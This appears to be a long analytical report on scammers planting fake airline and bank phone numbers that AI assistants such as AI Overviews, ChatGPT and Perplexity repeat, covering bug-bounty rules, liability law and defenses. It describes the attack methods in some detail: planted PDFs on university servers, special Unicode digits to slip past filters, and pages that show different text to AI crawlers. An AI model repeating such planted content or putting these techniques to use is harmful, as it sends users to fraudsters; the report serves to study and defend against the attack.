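Google's exclusion is older than AI Overviews. In its criteria for AI bug reports, Google (2023) listed as out of scope using a product to generate "misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session". The words "in your own session" suggest that Google was thinking of people who coax a chatbot into a bad answer and then report it. A traveler who asks for Delta's number and gets a scammer's is a different case, because someone else manipulated the answer.

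Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained the same exclusion in March 2025. But they also covered "abuse risks", product features that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google explained that an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so the remedy is to protect the feature against exploitation at scale rather than close a single loophole. An AI Overview that repeats planted phone numbers fits that description well.

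In an example about Google Maps, the rules say Google would accept a report of a technique for changing a business's rating with fake reviews that its systems fail to catch, but not a report that a particular business probably has fake ratings. By that logic, a list of 374 targeted brands might not qualify, but a demonstrated method of getting phone numbers past Google's filters might. The special Unicode characters that Globes described could be part of such a method.

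Under another rule, though, a fake phone number probably would not qualify. Google accepted reports of poisoned training data only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. A phone number in an AI Overview changes nothing in a traveler's Google account. The traveler loses money by calling the number and reading out a card number.

In October 2025, Google moved AI issues into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what qualifies, including attacks that modify a victim's account, leak sensitive information or extract a model's parameters. AI features in Search and the Gemini app are in the top reward tier. The program therefore covers the products the researchers tested, but not the kind of problem they reported.

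The program does reward some attacks that help with phishing, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* also notes. To qualify, an attack has to inject HTML, the code that web pages are written in, into a Google-branded site, and the HTML has to persist, reach other users and carry no warning that a user supplied it. A fake Chase login form on a Google page could meet those conditions. A fake Chase phone number in an AI Overview can also reach many users under Google's name, but it is plain text that Google's model wrote.

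Google told researchers that a reward program isn't the right format for problems with content. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that feedback tools inside the products record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose a model's behavior and retrain it.

That makes sense for a number the model invented, but less for a planted one, which the model may have copied accurately from a page. Retraining Gemini won't remove the source of a planted number, such as a PDF on a university's server.

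### Google's spam rules

Google's spam rules are a better fit. Google defines spam in Search as including attempts to manipulate its AI-generated responses, and pages that break the policy aren't supposed to appear in results. PPC Land (2026) dates this wording to May 15, 2026, and describes it as a clarification of existing rules, not a new rule. So four months before the Dark Sourcery report, Google's written rules already forbade much of what these scammers do.

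The wording refers to Google Search, which includes AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is less clear what this means for the separate Gemini app, which the researchers also tested.

The spam policy is also aimed at pages and the people who publish them. Google can enforce it by removing a page with a fake Lufthansa number, and the AI Overview may then give the right number. But enforcing the policy doesn't require anyone to examine why the AI Overview used a stranger's PDF as evidence of an airline's phone number.

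### OpenAI's security and safety programs

OpenAI handles security and safety problems separately, and Globes doesn't specify which team closed the report. OpenAI (2025) has a policy for assigning CVE numbers, which identify software flaws in a public catalog. It covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems. It excludes hallucinations and other problems with what a model writes, and directs people to separate channels for AI safety.

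In March 2026, OpenAI opened one of those channels, a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts cases in which an attacker's text makes an AI agent, a product that acts on the user's behalf, do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time.

A planted phone number probably doesn't fall under that rule, because the page usually contains no instructions to the model, and ChatGPT only writes an answer while the customer makes the call. It would be different if an agent, acting on its own, entered the customer's card details on a scammer's website.

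The researchers have a better case under another clause, which says OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The path to harm is short here, since the customer only has to call the number. It is less clear what the remediation steps would be. Removing one page is a discrete step but may achieve little. Changing how ChatGPT chooses phone numbers might achieve a lot, but it is closer to redesigning the product than to fixing a bug.

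An occasional wrong answer would be hard to report even under the safety program. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for high-severity issues that are consistently reproducible, but most of the researchers' results were statistical.

### How many attempts would OpenAI have needed?

If a fake number appeared in 5% of ChatGPT's answers to a question about Lufthansa, an OpenAI employee who asked the question once would have a 5% chance of seeing it. Asking 20 times would raise the chance to 64%, and reaching 95% would take 59 attempts.

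The last column of the table, calculated with the same arithmetic, shows the highest error rate compatible with each run of correct answers. At that rate, a run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening.

| Attempts, all with the right number | Chance of this if 5% of answers are wrong | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
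| 59 | 5% | 5% |

Five correct answers in a row could therefore occur even if nearly half of all answers contained a scam number. Globes didn't report how many times OpenAI tried. If it tried only a few times, a "not reproducible" result is very weak evidence against the researchers' findings.

The 50% threshold for hijacked agents would not work for a problem like this one. If a fake number appears in 5% of answers, the chance of seeing it in at least five of ten attempts is about 1 in 16,000.

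OpenAI does have a good reason to want reproducible reports, because its engineers need to know whether a fix worked. Suppose they change something, ask the question 20 times and never see the fake number. If the number had been appearing in 5% of answers, they would have a 36% chance of that result even if the change did nothing.

Running more attempts would solve that problem, and software can do it. Asking one question 59 times for each of the 374 brands comes to 22,066 attempts. Unit 42 sent about 31 times as many prompts in its study of web addresses, so a company of OpenAI's size could surely run a test this large.

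OpenAI could also have checked the researchers' documented examples without reproducing the answers. An employee could have opened the page cited in a saved answer, looked for the phone number there and asked Lufthansa whether it was genuine.

### What the companies said in 2025

Both companies had responded differently a year earlier, when The Washington Post asked them about the fake cruise line number that Alex Rivlin called. Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that a Google spokesperson said AI Overviews and search results generally direct people to official information. Google had removed the examples the Post sent it and was working on "broader improvements to address rarer queries like these".

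OpenAI said some of the pages with the fake number had gone offline, and that its systems can take time to reflect such changes. According to Werner (2025), in *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud*, OpenAI said "many" of the pages were gone, so it's hard to know how thorough the cleanup was. Neither summary includes an objection from OpenAI that ChatGPT's answers vary.

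These statements are consistent with the later refusals, because the Post's reporter had asked about one phone number, which the companies could look up and act on, while the Israeli researchers had asked two security programs to recognize a whole class of problem. Still, Google removed a number in response to a reporter's question but turned down a report covering hundreds of brands under its program's rules.

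Ordinary users have sometimes seen a result change too. Android Authority mentioned a Reddit user who got a scam number from Google when trying to contact British Airways. The user reported it and wrote three months later that the result was fixed, though the report may not have been the reason. A correction at Google doesn't protect people who use another company's assistant. Perplexity, for example, gave Aurascape a scam number for the same airline.

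Dark Sourcery also makes Google's remark about "rarer queries" look weaker. A question about a cruise shuttle in Venice may well be rare, but the researchers' list includes Delta, Chase and Bank of America, whose customers presumably look for phone numbers often. Still, a question about a famous company could be worded in a rare way, and the researchers' count doesn't show how often common wordings return fake numbers.

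In October 2026, Couch-Friedman was still describing scam numbers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so any improvements Google had made by then hadn't ended the problem.

The cruise lines Disney and Princess didn't respond to requests for comment. Jacobs noted that Royal Caribbean lists its real number on its website, in its app and on its invoices, although Rivlin had looked for it in the app without success.

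### Is a poisoned answer a security flaw?

Google and OpenAI can point out that nobody broke into anything. The scammer published a page, the assistant found it through an ordinary search, and the customer chose to call. Deleting the page may not help much because copies remain elsewhere, so there is no obvious technical fix.

They would also have trouble accepting every wrong answer as a security report. Xu and colleagues alone found about 4,000 claims in AI Overviews that conflicted with the cited pages. If each one qualified, reports of stolen data could get lost among reports of minor errors, such as wrong opening hours.

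GASA's *From Search to Messaging* describes AI-powered protections that Google has added to Search, Chrome and Android, and mentions fake customer service listings among their targets. So turning away a report to its reward program doesn't mean that Google ignores these scams.

Impersonated companies such as Lufthansa can't edit ChatGPT's answers or delete a file from a university's server. The researchers wrote to the companies' security teams, whose job is to protect company systems. A fraud or brand protection department might have taken more interest, since its work includes dealing with people who pretend to be the company.

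Lasker argued that consumers will remain "completely unprotected" as long as the tech companies refuse to treat "AI-generated disinformation" as a security vulnerability. "Completely" goes too far, given Google's spam rules and the numbers it removed in 2025. The phrase "AI-generated disinformation" also suggests a hallucination, which both companies exclude, although here a scammer wrote the false number and the AI repeated it. If the researchers used similar language in their reports, they may have made a refusal more likely.

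His underlying complaint is stronger. A customer asks the assistant a normal question and reaches a scammer through its answer, which an outsider has deliberately influenced. That influence distinguishes a planted number from an innocent mistake about opening hours. The companies could accept reports of planted numbers without also accepting reports of innocent mistakes by requiring evidence of a deceptive source, as the researchers' definition of an attack does.

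The dispute is partly about what "integrity" means. In computer security, a system keeps its integrity if nobody alters its data or software without permission. ChatGPT meets that standard even when it gives a bank's customers a criminal's phone number. The researchers care about the integrity of the answer, which OpenAI's CVE policy doesn't cover.

Google's older category of abuse risk fits this much better than "vulnerability", which is probably the wrong word, at least in the narrow sense of a loophole that needs a patch. Abuse risk includes features that work as designed but still need protection from people who exploit them at scale.

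The label affects how companies handle a report. Google promises in its abuse rules that security engineers will assess a report, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and to share noteworthy progress. For a fake Lufthansa number in a university PDF, the airline can point to the university, the university can delete its one copy, and OpenAI can close the report when the number doesn't reappear. The next traveler can still get the scammer's number even if all three follow their own rules.

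## Who is liable for the loss?

Suppose a traveler asks an AI assistant for Lufthansa's phone number, gets a scam number, calls it and loses $1,000. The traveler could try to recover the money from the scammer, a bank or card company, the assistant's maker, the website that hosted the planted page, or Lufthansa. No court in the United States, the European Union or Israel appears to have ruled on a scam number in an AI answer, so any estimate of the traveler's chances has to rely on rules and rulings about other kinds of disputes.

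The scammer owes the money in all three places, because taking it was fraud. In the United States, a rule against impersonating businesses, in effect since April 2024, also helps the Federal Trade Commission seek refunds for victims in court. But the call center may be in another country, and the traveler probably knows only a false name and a number that soon stops working. Most victims will do better to start with the company that handled the payment.

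### Did the traveler approve the payment?

Refund rights depend mostly on who made the payment. If the scammer notes down a card number and later charges $1,000 that the traveler never agreed to, the charge is unauthorized. If the traveler agrees to pay $1,000 for a new ticket, the payment usually counts as authorized, even though the scammer lied to get that agreement. One call can lead to both kinds of payment. Alex Rivlin agreed to pay $768 for his cruise shuttle, but not to the two charges that followed.

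American law caps a credit card holder's share of unauthorized charges at $50. For debit cards and bank transfers, the cap is usually the same if the customer reports the problem within two business days, and it rises after that. The official commentary on these rules treats a transfer as unauthorized when the person who made it got the customer's card or access code through fraud. So a caller who reads out a code to a scammer can still claim a refund if the scammer then makes the transfer, but a caller who sends the $1,000 through their own banking app generally can't.

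A traveler who paid by credit card may also be able to dispute the charge. Federal law allows this when the seller did not deliver goods or services as agreed, if the cardholder writes to the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This is less useful to a traveler who received a valid ticket at three times the normal price than to one who received no ticket, because the seller did deliver something.

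In the European Union, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud by the customer, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Customers have no general right to a refund of a payment they approved, although the card networks' own dispute rules may help. In practice, customers seem to bear most of the cost. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that payment companies in Ireland recorded €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, of which their customers bore €84 million.

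### A new European refund right

A new EU Payment Services Regulation would extend refunds to some payments that the customer approved. National governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. It would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

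The compromise text of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives consumers a full refund if a scammer posing as their bank manipulated them into paying. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank can refuse only if it proves that the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Calling a number from an AI answer probably isn't gross negligence, which the text describes as "a significant degree of carelessness".

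The bank refund rule wouldn't help the traveler who called a fake Lufthansa number, because Lufthansa isn't their bank. It might not even help someone who called a fake number for their bank, because the scammer has to use "communication channels attributed to" the bank. The customer could argue that an AI answer attributed the number to the bank. The bank could reply that the rule is about misuse of its real phone line, for example by a scammer who makes the bank's number appear on the customer's screen. The explanatory notes extend the refund to fake copies of a bank's website or app but don't mention fake phone numbers. A court would probably have to settle this.

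Another provision could help more callers because it applies no matter who the scammer pretended to be. The sending and receiving banks must both monitor a payment for signs of fraud, and the customer's bank must refund it if it can't show that both did so.

| What happened | United States | EU today | EU under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer used stolen card details | Refund, minus up to $50 on a credit card | Refund, usually minus up to €50 | Much the same |
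| Caller approved a card payment and got nothing | Dispute possible on a credit card | Card network's dispute rules | Refund if a bank skipped fraud monitoring |
| Caller sent money to a fake airline | No general right | No general right | Refund if a bank skipped fraud monitoring |
| Caller sent money to an impostor of their own bank | No general right | No general right | Full refund, if the planted number counts as the bank's channel |

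EU lawmakers considered requiring refunds for every fraudulent payment but decided against it. According to the notes to the regulation, that option would be disproportionate and very costly for banks, and customers might become less careful. As a result, many callers who approved a payment get no refund and would have to seek compensation from the companies that showed them the number.

### Whose words are in an AI answer?

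In the United States, the first obstacle to a claim against Google or OpenAI would be Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information supplied by someone else. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop. Google would therefore argue that the phone number came from the scammer, and the traveler would argue that Google's model wrote the answer.

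A 2019 ruling about locksmiths favors Google. Legitimate locksmiths had sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo because scam competitors' false local addresses appeared as pins on the companies' maps. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Section 230 protected the search engines because the pins only translated information the scammers had supplied (*Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google*). An AI Overview does something similar when it copies a phone number from a page planted by scammers.

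The traveler could cite Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman. In a 2023 comment quoted in Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Cox argued that the law is no defense when ChatGPT creates the content at issue. The law blog post *Large Libel Models* also argues that Google could be liable for its AI's statements even where it wouldn't be liable for search results.

According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, AI companies are likely to argue that their models merely "remix" existing information, but this defense is weakest when the false information didn't exist before. A planted number already existed on the scammer's page, so Google may have a better defense when a criminal planted the number than when its own model made one up.

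The traveler's best reply is probably that Google did more than repeat the number. Its model may have chosen another page over the airline's own, left out any sign that the sources disagreed, and presented the result as the official number. But if the planted page also described the number as official, Google could argue that it was repeating the scammer's claim.

The nearest American rulings on AI and financial fraud concern advertising. People who lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over scam ads on Facebook. In March 2026, a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. In the related case *Suddeth v. Meta*, the court accepted the defense because the victims had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. The Bouck victims still lost a few months later, when the court ruled that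 federal securities law blocked their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

Even the part of *Bouck* that helps the traveler has limited force. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, and that other courts don't have to follow the decision. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a 2024 case in which a judge in the same federal district let X keep its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. Both decisions can be right, because removing someone's post is different from writing a new sentence.

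Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson argue that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230's protection to generative AI when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, according to the firm's summary, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

### The lawsuits over false AI answers

Most American cases about AI answers are defamation suits. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. Customers had canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but the government had never sued it (PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*). Google moved the case to federal court. No court appears to have ruled on whether Google is liable.

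Wolf River claims that none of the pages Google cited contained the false story (Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*). James Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar claim. He alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint in October (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). In July, Google also failed to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed (Claims Journal, 2026).

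These decisions let the plaintiffs' cases continue but don't establish that Google owes them anything. OpenAI won a similar case outright in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled in *Walters v. OpenAI* against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. One reason was that, given the circumstances and ChatGPT's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact.

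The traveler's complaint also differs from those of Wolf River and Keene, who sued over false statements Google made about them to other people. The traveler relied on a false answer about Lufthansa, so defamation law does not help. If the answer harmed anyone's reputation, it was the airline's.

### Negligence and product liability

Without a defamation claim, the traveler could still sue for negligence. The traveler would have to prove that Google owed its users a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. American courts are often unwilling to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. They make an exception when a business carelessly gives false information to people who rely on it, but they usually limit this to a small group of recipients, such as a client who commissions a valuation. The exception is hard to apply to a free answer available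 to anyone online.

Publishers can be protected from liability even when readers are seriously harmed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in it. Google could argue that a wrong phone number is a much less serious error. The traveler could respond that Google's model generated the answer, whereas Putnam hadn't written the book.

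Google would also blame the scammer, whose crime came between its answer and the loss. But a crime doesn't always free the earlier party from liability, especially if that party could have foreseen it. Google removed scam numbers from its results in 2025, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen more of them. Its refusal of the Israeli report might also help the traveler a little on this point.

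Product liability looks even less promising for a $1,000 loss, because it mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. Some plaintiffs have avoided Section 230 by attacking a product's design instead of what users posted. *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* (Jones, 2026) describes verdicts worth more than $381 million against Meta and Google on that theory, in cases about harm to children. A traveler could make a similar argument, for example that the assistant should never have taken a phone number from a stranger's PDF, but the loss would still be only financial.

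The size of the loss is another obstacle, because a lawyer would cost more than $1,000. A class action would be awkward because each caller may have received a different answer. At least in 2025, OpenAI's terms for American users also sent most disputes to arbitration and capped its liability at $100 for people who paid nothing.

### The Munich ruling

A Munich court has gone further than any American court in treating an AI answer as Google's own statement. Two publishing companies found that searches for their names plus the German word for "fraud scheme" produced AI Overviews with false accusations. They sent Google a formal warning on February 2, 2026. A search eight days later still returned much the same text, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

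The court found that the AI Overview was an independent answer, not a list of search results, because it combined material from several sources in a new structure. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument, as Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW. The Georgia court in *Walters* took nearly the opposite view of warnings against trusting AI blindly.

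The Munich injunction, issued on May 28, orders Google to stop spreading the claims. It isn't final, because Google is appealing (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* contrasts the ruling with a Frankfurt decision from September 2025, in which plastic surgeons lost a case over an AI Overview.

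Lufthansa might be able to use the same reasoning to make Google stop giving out a scam number as the airline's. The traveler would have a harder time getting money. German negligence law covers harm to things such as health and property, but generally not purely financial loss. Under the German civil code, someone who merely gives advice or a recommendation also doesn't owe compensation for the results, unless a contract, a tort or another law makes them responsible. Other EU countries are more generous. Under a broad rule in French law, for example, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, and that damage can include financial loss.

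The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't fill this gap. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after that date. However, it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not purely financial loss. Its preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court had already taken a similar view of printed advice in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

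The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, which would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but it abandoned the plan in 2025.

### The website that hosted the page

The scammer's page may have been on Medium, Google Sites or a university's server. In the United States, Section 230 protects such a host more clearly than it protects the maker of an assistant, because someone else wrote the page. The host is usually protected even after it has been warned. In 1995 someone posted fake ads on America Online for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to the company, but the posts and the angry calls continued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the company wasn't liable, even though it knew about the posts.

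A warning matters much more in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but can lose that protection if it learns of the content and doesn't remove it quickly. Even then, the traveler needs a claim under national law to make the host pay. The act also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a service's breach of its duties. A university may not count as a hosting service, because the definition is meant for services normally provided for payment.

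The Payment Services Regulation would add a more direct route to recovering money from platforms, though the money would go to the bank. Suppose a German bank refunds a customer €1,000 after a scammer on Google Sites posed as the bank. The bank must report the page to Google. If Google leaves it up and the bank has to refund another customer who loses €1,000 through the same page, the bank could recover that second refund from Google. It probably couldn't recover the first, because Google didn't yet know about the page.

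This rule applies to companies that store other people's content. It could make Google pay as the host of Google Sites, but it probably wouldn't cover an AI Overview or ChatGPT answer that repeated the number. It also covers only refunds for unauthorized payments and for impersonation of the customer's own bank. If the traveler approved a payment to someone posing as Lufthansa, a website that ignored a warning would owe the bank nothing under this rule.

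Under the Digital Services Act, European regulators can also fine large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but victims don't receive the money. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

### If the caller is in Israel

Israel has no general equivalent of Section 230, and its negligence law is more open to this kind of claim. Its Supreme Court accepted in the 1950s that a person could be liable for financial loss caused by their careless statement. An Israeli traveler would still have to persuade a court that Google owed a duty of care to everyone who reads an AI Overview, and that Google's carelessness caused the loss despite the scammer's crime.

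The Consumer Protection Law prohibits a business from misleading consumers about important details of a transaction. This prohibition fits the scam call center well, but Google is a less obvious defendant because it didn't sell the ticket.

Israel's Payment Services Law of 2019 limits customers' losses from card misuse to a few hundred shekels if they report it promptly. But customers can lose that protection if they hand over their card details or codes, which is how these scammers usually get them. It is debatable whether customers who were tricked into doing so should lose it. As in other countries, a payment that the customer approved is harder to recover.

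An Israeli customer may be able to sue in Israel. In 2018 Israel's Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause in Facebook's terms that required users to sue in California. But it accepted the clause that applied Californian law, so an Israeli court could end up applying American law under a similar contract.

### Does Lufthansa have to pay?

People sometimes cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as evidence that an airline is liable for what a chatbot tells its customers. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity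 responsible for its own actions.

The tribunal's reasoning depended on Air Canada's control of its own website. Lufthansa doesn't control ChatGPT or a scammer's PDF, and it gave the traveler no false information. An airline generally doesn't owe customers compensation when a stranger pretends to be its staff. It may choose to pay anyway, as Delta did for the woman who got a fake number from her travel agency.

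The answer could change if the false number came from the airline itself, for instance because its website still listed an old line that scammers had taken over. Meta came close to the situation in *Moffatt* when its chatbot confirmed a fake Facebook support number as genuine, because Meta was both the impersonated company and the chatbot's maker.

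## What would stop it?

For a planted number to cost a traveler money, a host has to publish the page, a search engine has to index it, an assistant has to repeat the number, a phone carrier has to connect the call, and a bank or card company has to move the money. Any of them could interrupt the scam, but few of them lose money if they don't. Banks and card companies sometimes do, but they are involved only at the last step.

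### Hosts

Planted PDFs are easiest to stop at the upload form. A university can require a login, or keep strangers' files out of search results until an employee has looked at them. But the university has to do this work to protect Lufthansa's customers, so it's easy to put off. Deleting the files without changing the form does little, because scammers come back to the same sites.

Medium, Google Sites and Yelp are built for strangers to publish on, so they have to moderate what gets posted. Zhang and colleagues mention that the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements changed their practices after press coverage of the Cornell research, because they recognized the same kind of attack there. The researchers didn't measure how long poisoned posts survive moderation on any platform.

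A moderator can also view a planted page and see nothing wrong. The AI security company SPLX built websites that showed one text to people and another to AI crawlers, the software that collects pages for assistants. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* (2025) describes SPLX's page for an invented designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while crawlers received a text calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur", which AI tools then repeated. A scammer could hide a phone number from a university's staff in the same way. A search company could detect this by fetching each page twice, the second time as an ordinary browser, but that would add work for every page it checks.

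Google has begun to put pressure on hosts. In October 2026 it extended its advice on preventing user-generated spam to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, took the change as a sign of more manual actions, which are penalties that Google's staff impose on a site. A host that could lose its place in Google's results has a stronger reason to remove spam.

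### Search indexes

Google can remove a planted page from its results for everyone at once. Its spam rules prohibit content that hackers add to a site, pages generated in bulk to manipulate rankings, and lists of phone numbers without substantial added value.

The same rules help explain why scammers want a university's address. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. It has a site reputation policy against outsiders who exploit this, but the policy exempts forums and other sites built for users' posts. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't penalize pages under that policy, though it may rank them separately from the rest of the site. Separate ranking might be enough to counter a fake Lufthansa PDF, because the scammer chose the university for its reputation.

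In February 2026 Google told WIRED that its protections were "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews", in a statement quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. The quoted statement contains no figures.

The best available measurement of Google's enforcement concerns a different kind of spam, lists in which a company ranks itself first. Lily Ray, who studies search results, found that citations of such lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38% (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83% left out the company that had put itself first. So a cited page doesn't always have its intended effect, but this offers less protection against fake phone numbers, because an assistant can take the other names from a biased list, while a planted page usually has only one number on it.

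Enforcement can also come too late, since a scammer may need a page to last only a few days. A spam update in August 2026 seems to have targeted mass-produced AI pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). Two months later, Google's John Mueller said the company's systems would "eventually" catch up with low-effort tactics for ranking in AI search (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

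In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) cited the Cornell research as a reason to expect enforcement to be difficult. If the false text is one comment in an otherwise honest Reddit thread, Google can hardly remove the whole thread.

Moving a page down the rankings may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues point out that a traditional spammer has to raise a page's rank, whereas someone writing for AI only needs the page to be among those an assistant retrieves. Few people scroll to the thirtieth result, but an assistant that reads dozens of pages might read it. Google's penalties may also do little to protect people who ask ChatGPT, which mostly retrieves pages that are far from the top of Google's results.

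### Filters inside the assistant

The assistant's maker controls the last step before the customer sees the number. It could add a filter there, but this would use computing power and require it to withhold some answers.

The bluntest filter ignores sites where the public can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, one of their research programs. Co-STORM then used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automated grader scored its reports 4.26 out of 5 instead of 4.30. The researchers suspect that the grader missed some of what was lost, such as first-hand experience. Such experience is useful for restaurant advice but isn't needed to find Delta's phone number. The filter would still let through a PDF on a hacked university site.

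Another common filter discards text that a language model scores as improbable, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The Cornell team's poisoned snippets read more smoothly than real posts, so this filter would have discarded the real posts first. Having a model judge every page it retrieves would have increased the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and the researchers didn't report how accurate those judgments would be.

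Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, got much better results. They gave five models questions, each with ten web pages, one of which they had rewritten with a GEO method. A ranking program chose five pages, and the model wrote its answer from those. For their defense, GEO Defender, they trained the ranking program to rank the original page, or another honest one, above the rewritten version. They also gave the model written lessons drawn from earlier successes and failures.

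| Defense | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages, compared with a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

Warning models about manipulated sources barely helped. GPT-5.5 responded most to the warning, but it also used far less of the honest material.

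GEO Defender worked against four GEO methods that the researchers had left out of its training, but it might do worse against fake helplines. The rewritten pages were still factually accurate, so the program learned to recognize a style of writing. An airline that hires a GEO agency for its help pages may end up with the same style. Each search also contained nine honest pages, but a search for a little-known support line could return mostly planted ones.

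*GEO-Flag* (2026) combines a similar detector with a check on the links that an optimized page cites as evidence. A page that only gives a phone number may not cite anything.

If an assistant counted all copies of a page as one source, scammers couldn't make a number look confirmed by copying the page, at least until they had an AI model reword each copy. It might be simpler for the assistant to refuse any number that web pages attribute to several unrelated companies, since Woodard and Aurascape both found scammers using one number for more than one airline. Nobody appears to have tested this. Scammers could respond by using a separate number for each airline, but that would raise their costs.

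### Only numbers from the company's own site

Under a stricter rule, the assistant may give a phone number for a company only if the number appears on a domain that the assistant's maker has verified as the company's, regardless of how the page reads.

Take Aurascape's question to Perplexity about the Emirates reservations number. Under the rule, Perplexity would take these steps:

1. Look up Emirates in a list of domains that people have checked.
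2. Search that domain for phone numbers.
3. Convert every number to plain digits, so that emojis, circled digits and letters make no difference.
4. Give a number only if it appears there, and otherwise link to the airline's site.

The scam number that Perplexity gave Aurascape fails at the last step, assuming that Emirates doesn't list it. Finding the number in thousands of Yelp reviews, YouTube descriptions and university PDFs, or in archived copies of them, wouldn't change the result, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether any of those pages is honest.

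The list of domains can't come from the model's memory, which was unreliable in Netcraft's test of login pages. An existing directory may not be a good substitute for the company's site, since a Google business listing may give a head office number instead of a customer service line.

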